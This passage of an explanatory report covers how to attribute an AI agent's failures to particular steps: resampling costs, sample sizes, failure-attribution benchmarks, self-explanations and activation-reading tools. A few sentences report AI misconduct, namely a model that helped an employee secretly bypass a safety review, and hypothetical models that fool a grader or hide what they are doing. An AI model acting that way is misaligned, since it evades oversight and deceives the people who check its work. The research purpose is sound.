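|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 29 |
| 50% and 30% | 91 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

The shop's 100 runs per version were more than enough for the sentence about the colleague, but far too few to distinguish the first two steps of run 52, where the refund rates were 40% and 38%. That would take about 9,300 continuations from each step. Rare failures also take a lot of computing time to study, because most of it goes into runs where nothing goes wrong. At a failure rate of 1%, even 4,700 runs contain only about 47 failures.

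Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for repetitions of their full 500-task software-repair benchmark. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 repetitions per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 runs. For an agent that solves a third of its tasks, the formula above would give about twice as many. Fewer are needed here because every repetition uses the same tasks, and a task that the agent always solves or always fails adds no variation. An engineer who studies many tickets should therefore use the same ones in both versions, although the result then applies only to those tickets.

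### Testing 60 steps at once

Suppose an engineer tests each step of a 60-step run separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if no step matters, she should expect about three false alarms. If the tests are independent, she has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, the threshold for each step becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.08%, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.34. Telling 50% from 30% then takes 202 runs per version instead of 91, so running 60 tests instead of one only about doubles the runs needed for each test.

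The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Canale and Soulis applied it to their 78 comparisons of diagnosers, and none remained significant. Without it, Grok 4.7 would have counted as better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all the models were equally good, about four of 78 uncorrected tests would look significant by chance.

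Neither correction removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest effect. Suppose the engineer tests 60 steps, none of which matters, and compares 100 runs with 100 controls for each. If the failure rate is 50%, the largest measured effect will typically be about 16 percentage points. She can get a fair estimate by retesting the step with the largest effect on new runs.

### The cost of resampling every step

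A continuation from step 1 of a 60-step run takes about 60 steps, while a continuation from step 60 takes one. If the continuations are as long as the rest of the original run, resampling each of T steps K times takes

$$K\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = K\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

steps. With T = 60 and K = 100, that is 183,000 steps, or 3,050 times the original run. Testing one sentence in the prompt, with 100 complete runs of each version, would take 12,000.

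The price depends mostly on how much input the model processes. Transcripts of the failed runs that Canale and Soulis analysed averaged 14,347 tokens. Suppose a similar run starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, tools and ticket, and each of its 60 steps adds 100 tokens from the model and 100 from a tool. The final transcript has 14,000 tokens, but the model receives the whole context again at every step, so even the original run uses 474,000 input tokens.

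Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the processed beginning of a context and charges less for using it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 as ordinary input, $10 to store, $0.20 to reuse, and $40 as output. Resampling all 60 steps 100 times would cost:

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context the model has already processed | 1,770 million | $14,158 | $354 |
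| New context | 36 million | $287 | $359 |
| Text the model writes | 18 million | $732 | $732 |
| Total | | $15,177 | $1,445 |

The original run would cost $4.03 without caching and $0.47 with it.

Caching works especially well here because all 100 continuations from a step share the same beginning. The standard cache lasts only five minutes, so the software should run the continuations close together. It should also wait for the first one to store the context before starting the others.

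The example leaves out two expenses that could exceed everything in the right-hand column. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each action, that adds $7,320. Tool use may also incur fees. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so searching at every step would add $1,830.

These dollar figures will go out of date faster than the step counts. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 for input and $50 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

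### The bill and the wait

Running continuations in parallel shortens the wait without changing the number of steps. If each step takes 5 seconds, 183,000 steps would take 10.6 days one after another, or about two and a half hours with 100 continuations running at a time. If all 6,000 ran at once, the engineer would wait only as long as the longest one takes, about 5 minutes, though providers limit how many requests a customer can send. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for some models, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

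Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in a batch for later processing, and this discount can be combined with the one for caching. OpenAI offers the same batch discount for GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as 30% off for answers within two hours and 40% off within eight, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

These discounts suit agents poorly because each step depends on the one before. A 60-step continuation needs 60 requests in sequence, which would take five days if each took the full two hours, or 20 days if each took eight. The discounts are more useful for experiments that need only one reply per run, such as regenerating a chain of reasoning up to its final answer.

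### Why exact Shapley values are out of reach

Using exact Shapley values to divide the blame for a failure among steps requires knowing the failure rate for every possible set of steps that keep their recorded actions. Each step is either in a set or not, so each additional step doubles the number of sets. Ten steps have 1,024 sets, 20 have about a million, and 60 have more than a billion billion.

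Software can instead estimate the values by adding the T recorded actions back one at a time in M random orders. This takes M × T evaluations rather than 2^T.

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how quickly such estimates improve. They simulated an economy and a stock market in which language-model agents worked, spent and traded, and looked for the actions behind sudden instability. To test accuracy, they used four agents acting over five time steps. This gave 20 actions, few enough to calculate the exact values too. They compared the exact and estimated values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. The table gives the range of averages across five models and both simulations.

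| Random orders | Simulations | Cosine similarity to exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.663 to 0.976 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.950 to 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.991 to 0.999 |
| All sets | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues chose 1,000 orders for the rest of their work. At a similarity of 0.99, the errors taken together are still about 14% as large as the values themselves, even with the best scaling. Errors of this size hardly affect the most important actions but can change the ranking of the minor ones.

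Their simulations were also easier to repeat than a typical agent run. They replaced actions outside the chosen set with fixed safe ones, such as holding all shares, so no agent had to choose again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, the agent does choose again, and each evaluation is a batch of runs with random results. For the 60-step example, 1,000 orders with one run per evaluation would take 60,000 runs and cost up to about $28,000 with caching. Each step's value would still have a margin of error of about 4 points if the failure rate were near 50%.

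A common shortcut is to stop adding actions once the result is close to its final value. *Causal Agent Replay* limits the total budget instead, because the shortcut can skip a decisive late step. Another option is to treat every ten consecutive steps as one block. Six blocks can be combined into only 64 sets, so running each set 100 times would take 6,400 runs.

### Reusing the same random draws

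Reusing random draws, which helped earlier to define what one particular run would have done, can also make averages more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave two models the same random numbers for each question. If X and Y are the two scores, then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

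The covariance is 0 when the draws are independent. If the draws are shared and the models tend to succeed and fail together, the covariance is positive, so the difference varies less. Sharing draws doesn't change the expected difference.

How much sharing draws can save depends on the refund rates. In the best case, every draw that leads to a refund without the sentence also leads to one with it. For rates of 40% and 10%, the variance then falls from 0.33 to 0.21, so the shop needs 36% fewer runs. For 50% and 40%, it falls from 0.49 to 0.09, which reduces the runs per version from 385 to 71. Sharing draws can therefore help most with small effects, which need the most runs.

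Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions in computer science. Using shared random draws made the comparison equally accurate with 40% fewer samples, and with up to 75% fewer for very similar models. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated, and sharing draws made no difference. The researchers proved that the method reduces variance in two simple cases, both with single-token answers. The method requires control over how the model turns probabilities into tokens.

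The benefit will probably be smaller for long agent runs, because they usually diverge early. After that, the 500th random number may affect a search term in one run and a refund in the other. Sharing the environment's randomness is easier. A simulated customer can use the same random number whenever the agent asks whether a colleague approved the refund, even if the agent asks at step 2 in one run and step 5 in another.

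The engineer has to calculate the margin from the differences within pairs, because the formula for independent runs doesn't account for the gain from sharing draws. She also shouldn't confuse the difference in rates with the proportion of pairs in which one version does better, since that proportion depends on how the draws are shared. In one test, Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked six models by how often a judge preferred their answers. An 8-billion-parameter model tied for first with its own compressed version when the draws were independent, but came first alone when they were shared.

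### Stopping early

The results of many experiments are clear before the planned number of runs is reached. But an engineer who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a change with no effect will appear significant at least once 14% of the time. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check lowers this rate to 5%.

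She can also stop early on steps that look unpromising. If the first 20 continuations from a step all end in a refund, the chance of avoiding one is probably low, because a 15% chance would produce this result only 4% of the time. Many of the late steps in a failed run would then need 20 continuations instead of 100. However, she will sometimes drop a step from which a rescue was possible but rare.

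Farzaneh and colleagues also saved work by using a stopping rule when generating sets of possible network reports. The sets still met their guarantee, with far fewer surplus reports than methods that generate a fixed number.

### Testing blocks before single steps

The engineer can also restart the run from fewer places. She might first measure the failure rate from steps 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51, which takes 21,000 steps with 100 continuations each. If the rate rises most between steps 11 and 21, she then tests the nine starting points in between. The two stages take 61,500 steps in total, instead of 183,000. That total would range from 25,500 if the largest rise was in the last ten steps to 70,500 if it was in the first ten.

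This can miss a harmful step if a helpful one in the same block cancels it out. Searching for the exact step may also be pointless if the failure built up gradually, as it did in most of the coding failures that Shen and colleagues studied. It would then be more accurate to name the block.

Bisection takes even less computation. The engineer chooses a threshold, such as a 70% chance of failure, and tests the middle of the run. If the chance is already above the threshold, she searches the first half; otherwise, she searches the second. Six tests can find where a 60-step run crosses the threshold, and with 100 continuations each they take roughly 6,000 to 30,000 steps. But she has to wait for each result before choosing the next test, so the search could take up to 25 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for testing every step in parallel.

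Bisection is valid only if the chance of failure never falls along the run. Agents sometimes improve their position, for example by finding a document they had overlooked. This may have happened in Canale and Soulis's late-delivery run, where none of the five placebo runs from step 34 succeeded but three of the five from step 42 did. Someone using bisection who tested step 34 would have concluded that the run was already lost and searched the earlier steps. With so few runs, the difference could be luck. If success were equally likely from both steps, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur 8% of the time. Testing a few widely spaced steps first would reveal a large rise and fall in the chance of failure.

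### Cheaper models

Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs one eightieth as much as Fable 5.2 for ordinary input and output. Resampling all 60 steps with caching would cost about $31 with Haiku, compared with $1,445 with Fable, but the result would describe Haiku's policy instead of the original agent's.

A cheaper model can still suggest which steps to test with the original agent. Canale and Soulis found that a diagnoser doesn't always need much computation. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 40.6 points with an average of 283 reasoning tokens per diagnosis and 45.2 with 3,385, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku's score rose more, from 32.3 to 47.4 points, when its reasoning grew from about 3,900 to 47,600 tokens. At Haiku's price, the longer reasoning costs less than 3 cents.

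If the diagnoser picks step 48 of 60, 100 corrected runs and 100 placebo runs from that step take 2,600 steps in total. That is about 1% of the steps needed to resample everything, but it tests only one repair.

### Searching with a fixed number of calls

Sometimes the engineer has no particular change to test and wants to find several that would alter the outcome. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, studied this problem with a limit of 30 calls to a language model. The tasks included rejected loan applications. The language model proposed changes, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, and a separate classifier decided whether the altered application would succeed.

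The software builds a tree in which each node is an altered application. To decide which one to develop next, it calculates

$$\text{UCT}(n) = \frac{W(n)}{N(n)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(n)}}$$

W is the total reward from node n so far and N is the number of visits, so the first term is the node's average reward. The second term is a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely visited. Rewards are higher for changes that the classifier is likely to accept, and for changes that are small or unlike earlier successes. With c = 1.414 and five visits to the parent, a node with an average reward of 0.5 after four visits scores 1.40. A node with an average of 0.3 after one visit scores 2.09, so the search tries it next.

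Asking for five proposals per call instead of one raised the average number of distinct successful changes from 7.45 to 75.20 across four datasets. Token use rose by only about a quarter, from 70,200 to 87,900, but the search took about four times as long, 232 seconds instead of 58.5. DiCE, an older method that doesn't use a language model, found 21 changes in about one second, and its solutions changed fewer features than those from Tabei's method. However, DiCE evaluated 10,000 altered applications, compared with about 127 for Tabei's method.

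Limiting the calls makes sense here because the classifier is fast and always gives the same answer to the same application. A stochastic agent needs many runs for every proposal. Thirty calls with five proposals each could produce 150 altered tickets, and running each one 29 times would take 4,350 runs. At $0.47 per run, testing the proposals would cost about $2,000. Generating them would take 87,900 tokens, which would cost less than $4 even at Fable 5.2's output price. For an agent, the budget should limit the number of test runs, and the search should drop weak proposals after the first few runs.

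## Can an explanation be trusted if the agent is never run again?

Resampling every step of a 60-step run costs about $1,445 with Claude Fable 5.2. For about 11 cents, the same model can read the 14,000-token transcript and name the step where the run went wrong. The agent can also explain itself, or software can examine its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. None of these three alternatives runs the agent again, so their explanations are only guesses about what new runs would show. The guesses are trustworthy if they usually match real reruns, but most published accuracy figures measure something else.

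### Reading the transcript

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this counterfactual without rerunning the agents. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

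The methods had a language model read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly narrow its search to one half of the remaining log. Reading step by step can take about as much compute as the original run.

Accuracy has since improved. The table compares methods on the two parts of Who&When, which consists of 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams and 58 longer runs by a hand-designed team. The figures come from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called SOAP. The two papers tested on different selections of runs, so small differences between their figures mean little.

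| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ErrorProbe, in which GPT-4o analyses the run and verifies the diagnosis | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives 51.6% as the highest published figure for the short runs.

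ReCast and SOAP feed the transcript to a separate open model and analyse that model's activations, so they work even if the agent's model is closed. ReCast learns from 1,496 failed runs with labelled steps and 1,044 successful ones. SOAP builds its reference from failed runs without labelled steps, although its settings were tuned on some labelled runs.

SOAP deals with a problem that its developers call downstream contamination. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and the later attempts to recover looked worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore gives each step a score S for how unusual its activations are, then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they depend on:

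$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

The weight w is the share of attention the model gives to step i while processing step t, and γ sets how much of the later scores to pass back. This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 61.4% to 61.8% on a larger collection of 2,226 runs.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead learn from successful runs and look for steps that deviate from them. They acknowledge that finding an anomaly "is not equivalent to causal attribution". SOAP's and ReCast's scores on Who&When don't establish causation either, because they measure agreement with annotators.

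### High scores without an explanation

A method can also score well because of how researchers chose the labels. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. In most failures, the agent gave up and handed the case to a human, although it could still have completed the task. No step had made failure unavoidable, so the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. In three groups of runs dominated by such failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o read the same runs and did worse in all three groups.

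Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to check whether the known correct actions could still complete the task after each change the agent had made. At least one step made the task impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. When they scored only these failures, rules based on position did little better than chance.

The range of 67 to 96% comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own collection, although Canale and Soulis cite it as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, the best position rule was right in only 12% of the long runs and 16% of the short ones. Reruns also give little support to blaming the last step by default. In ReplayRCA, forcing a strong model to correct the last step reduced its score by 17.1 points. When Shen and colleagues restarted 60 runs of a second coding agent from many points, the most damaging step came a median of 27% of the way through and was the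 last step in only 9 runs.

Readers and labels disagree partly because they define the decisive step differently. A Mistral model identified the labelled step in 41% of one group of airline runs. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, it identified the labelled step in 85%. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

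Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoided human judgement by creating the failures themselves. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error, and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. When Jin and colleagues ran tests on the text runs, GPT-5.6 Luna found the faulty step in 33.3% of runs when it read the whole log at once and in 63.6% when it read step by step. ReCast, which had trained on other runs from the same dataset, reached 91.4%.

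That 91.4% may not carry over to natural failures, because an injected error can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step on its own. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the injected error in all but one run. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, found 58.8% of the errors and lost only 4 points after the same change.

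Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures. A similar word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each scored 50.3% overall, but on the natural failures the classifier was right 20.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5%. Results on injected failures are therefore a weak guide for a team that wants to diagnose its own agent's mistakes.

### Asking the agent why

Asking the agent to explain itself takes one more reply. At Fable 5.2's prices, a short answer at the end of the 14,000-token transcript costs about 1 cent if the transcript is still in the cache and 12 cents otherwise. If the shop's agent answers, "I paid because a colleague had approved it", this implies that the agent would pay less often if the customer hadn't claimed that a colleague approved the payment. The shop can test that implication.

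Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such implications directly in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, they asked seven models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, given only age and education. Each model then had to give a self-generated counterfactual, changing the person's details so that its own prediction would flip. They had already collected each model's prediction for every combination of age and education, so they could check whether the change worked and whether a smaller one would have been enough.

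On the income task, the changes worked 97% of the time on average, but they were often far larger than necessary. On a similar task with house prices, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That would flip almost any prediction, so it reveals little about the point at which the model's prediction changes. Asking for the smallest change that would work lowered the success rate on the income task to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found a smallest possible change in 2.9% of cases without that instruction and 14.9% with it. Chance variation explains little of the failure. For one model, 91.4% of the failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, at temperature 1.

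In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own answers. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose by 12 points. When asked to identify their reasons before editing, the models made edits that better matched the words people considered important but flipped the answer less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a reader while becoming less accurate.

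Self-explanations look better under a less demanding test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in related situations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other models saw a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicted the next answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

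$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.2. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved.

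These experiments used a single answer to each question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests in general for overlooking variation between runs, and adds that the explanations can vary too. The shop should therefore ask for the explanation several times.

### Reading the agent's activations

Activations can help show which runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations at each step were from those in successful runs. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.787, meaning that it rated a random failed run as more unusual than a random successful one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation takes about a millisecond per run once the software has recorded the activations. However, if 5% of runs fail, three out of four alerts would be false. Activations were less useful for finding the step where a run went wrong. In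 the three groups where the last-step rule did well, choosing the step with the most unusual activations was right only 12 to 53% of the time.

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, tests whether activations help to explain a behaviour. The researchers first needed many explanations that they could check against experiments, so they built an automated system called CHIVE. It works in four stages:

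1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

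In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review. An investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", and without that line the model always refused.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects and don't treat the written explanations as correct. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The gap between these thresholds is useful because the difference in rates between two sets of 30 answers can have a margin of error of 25 points.

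Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either read only the transcript or could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

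None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second model under study and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings didn't help either.

The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. For true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the feature and the behaviour as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

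Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their test may understate the tools' value. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, while a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. In practice, researchers also use the tools to ask what a model believed, for example whether it knew that it was hiding something, and they focus on unusually specific outputs. The test necessarily leaves out cases where no clean experiment is possible, which is where the tools matter most. It also excludes tools that alter activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment.

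These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in harder cases. Even a claim about what a model believed often implies a counterfactual. For example, saying that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety reports.

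### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model its own transcript and a proposed edit, asked whether the edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured result. For the small model Qwen3-8B, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 28,330 investigations, which cost about $26,000. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B ran the investigations of its own behaviour.

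Both models improved substantially, including on two kinds of material that were not in the training data. In one, the model had to predict whether removing a planted hint from a question would change its answer. The other came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. A small model can thus learn to predict about as well as a much stronger outside model, but not clearly better.

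Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described effects that were often wrong.

The training did not appear to give the models private knowledge of themselves. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned from experiments on themselves and on the other, and an outsider with the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did. This seems to conflict with Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who attribute the advantage of self-explanations partly to self-knowledge. But the outside models in their study had no record of how the tested model behaved in other cases. The two results are compatible if self-explanations contain information that an outsider could also learn from enough examples.

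### When a checked guess can replace a rerun

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want causal claims about an agent's history to be based on new runs, because different agents can produce the same transcript. The transcript of run 52, for example, could come from an agent that pays the refund mainly because the customer says a colleague approved it, or from one that would have paid it regardless of her answer. New runs would tell the two agents apart, but anyone who reads only this transcript must give the same explanation for both and will be wrong about at least one.

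A transcript alone cannot prove a cause, but that doesn't mean every explanation needs its own experiment. A reader who knows how the agent usually behaves can make a good guess at the cause, and the shop can measure how often such guesses are right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard allows for this.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 failed runs of 60 steps, and a model reads each one and names a step. The engineer picks 100 of the runs at random. For each, she makes 100 continuations from just before the named step and 100 from just after it, at an average cost of about $48 per run with caching. If the step clearly raised the chance of failure in 80 of the 100 runs, she can expect the same in about 80% of the other 900, plus or minus 8 points. The whole check costs about $4,800, while resampling every step of all 1,000 runs would cost over $1.4 million. The check doesn't show whether another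 step mattered more, so she should also resample a few runs in full.

The sample has to resemble the cases that the shop wants to explain, so injected errors or unusually clear cases would be a poor choice. CHIVE's test leaves out effects between 15 and 50 points, so it would exclude the sentence about the colleague, which changed the refund rate by 30 points. A predictor's accuracy on CHIVE's claims therefore doesn't show how well it would judge that sentence.

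Reruns can also provide training data for a small model that only reads logs. *AgenTracer* (2026) labels failed runs by counterfactual replay and deliberate fault injection, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels. That model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18 points, but in the comparison by Jin and colleagues its accuracy was 37.3% on the short runs and 20.7% on the long ones. These scores again measure agreement with annotators, so they don't show how often a rerun would confirm the model's answers.

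Even a well-tested reader is only probably right about any single case. If it is right 80% of the time, an engineer can still use it to find common faults across hundreds of runs, because occasional errors won't hide a strong pattern. But an auditor who must decide why the agent paid one customer has a one-in-five chance of blaming the wrong step, and $48 is a small amount to spend on checking.

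## Should explanations be prepared in advance or produced when someone asks?

An auditor checking one payment can wait a day for the shop to restart the run and compare the results, but a customer in a chat window can't. A shop that gets thousands of such questions a year may also not want to pay for a new experiment each time. It can do some of the work before anyone asks, in three ways.

| Arrangement | Before a request | After a request |
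|---|---|---|
| Compute on demand | Nothing | Run the whole experiment |
| Store explanations | Explain many typical cases | Retrieve the explanation of the most similar case |
| Train a fast model | Teach a model to predict what the slow method would answer | Run the fast model once |
| Save the state | Save each case at the moment of decision | Restore the case and run the experiment |

### Questions that depend on who asks

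Some explanations are hard to prepare in advance because they depend on what the person asking had expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated taxi that earns a reward for delivering a passenger. An observer expects it to drive straight to the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. To explain this detour, the software changes a rule of the simulation, trains the taxi again, and checks whether it now does what the observer expected. The taxi still makes the detour when it can drive through walls, but not when it can drive without fuel, so the explanation is that it had to refuel.

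Each rule the software tries requires a full training run. The developers could train the taxi under 20 changed rules in advance and later compare the results with what an observer expects. But some explanations require a combination of changes, and 20 rules make 190 pairs, each requiring its own training run. Explanations from AXIS are also hard to prepare in advance, because its language model selects which simulations to run only after receiving the user's question.

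### Retrieving a stored explanation

When people keep asking the same kind of question, software can store the answers. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers, which assign each image to a category. Its system, POEM, builds on a slower method called ABELE. ABELE compresses an image into a short list of numbers, varies the numbers to create similar images, and has the classifier label them. It then fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that reproduces the labels. The branch that applies to the original image gives a rule for its category, and nearby branches show what changes would put it in a different category.

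POEM runs ABELE on up to 5,000 images in advance and stores the trees. For a new image, it looks for the nearest stored image that meets three conditions:

- The classifier assigns both images to the same category.
- The new image lies within the region that ABELE explored around the stored one.
- Both images follow the same branch of the stored tree.

If no stored image qualifies, POEM runs ABELE on the new image and stores the result. Otherwise, it uses the stored tree to generate example images, some in the same category and some just across the boundary.

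With 5,000 stored explanations and a neural network as the classifier, the results were:

| Images | Requests with a suitable match | Average time with POEM | Average time with ABELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.8% | 15 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Clothing | 99.4% | 13 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Handwritten letters | 72.2% | 51 seconds | 299 seconds |

Letters did worst because the same number of explanations had to cover 26 categories instead of 10. POEM's average times also seem to leave out requests without a match. For letters, 28% of requests needed a new ABELE explanation, which took 299 seconds. These requests alone would bring the average to 83 seconds. With them included, the average for letters is about two minutes.

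Russo and colleagues don't report how long it took to prepare the explanations, but 5,000 ABELE explanations at 230 seconds each would take 13 days on one machine. A store of 500 would take 32 hours, and it covered 88% of the requests for digits. The other 4,500 explanations save about 15 seconds per request on average, so preparing them would save time overall only after about 70,000 requests. It makes more sense to start with a small store and add explanations when requests come in that it can't answer.

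Russo and colleagues tested POEM only on classifiers, and its first condition would be hard to check for a stochastic agent. The agent may pay a refund in 40% of runs on one ticket and in 10% on another that differs by only one sentence. The shop would have to run the agent many times on the new ticket to find out whether the stored explanation applied.

### Training a network to give the answer

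A trained network can explain cases that aren't close to any stored one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network that takes an image and returns the Shapley values of its parts in a single calculation. Computing correct values for the training data would have taken too long, so they used a property of Shapley values instead. The software repeatedly picks an image x and a random set S of its parts, hides the rest, and adjusts the network to reduce the error

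$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

Here v(S) is the classifier's probability for a category when it receives only the parts in S, and φ is the value that the network predicts for each part. If the probability rises from 0.1 with every part hidden to 0.7 with two parts visible, the values of those two parts should add up to 0.6. If the network predicts 0.3 and 0.2, their sum is 0.1 too low, and the squared error is 0.01.

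No single set determines the right values, but Jethani and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest average error gives exact Shapley values. The proof assumes a flexible enough network, enough data, and predicted values that add up to the total effect. The software must also draw the sets in particular proportions, choosing very small and very large ones most often.

The trained FastSHAP network explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, or about 2.4 milliseconds each. KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates the values separately for every image, took 454 minutes for 1,000 images from one collection of photographs and 1,090 minutes for 1,000 from another. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes for the first collection and 146 for the second, so it saves time overall after about 1,530 and 135 images, respectively.

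FastSHAP needs more images to make up for its training time when the alternative is faster. GradCAM, which uses a classifier's internal signals and needs no training, explained 1,000 images from the first collection in 0.38 minutes. FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images before its total time, including training, matched GradCAM's.

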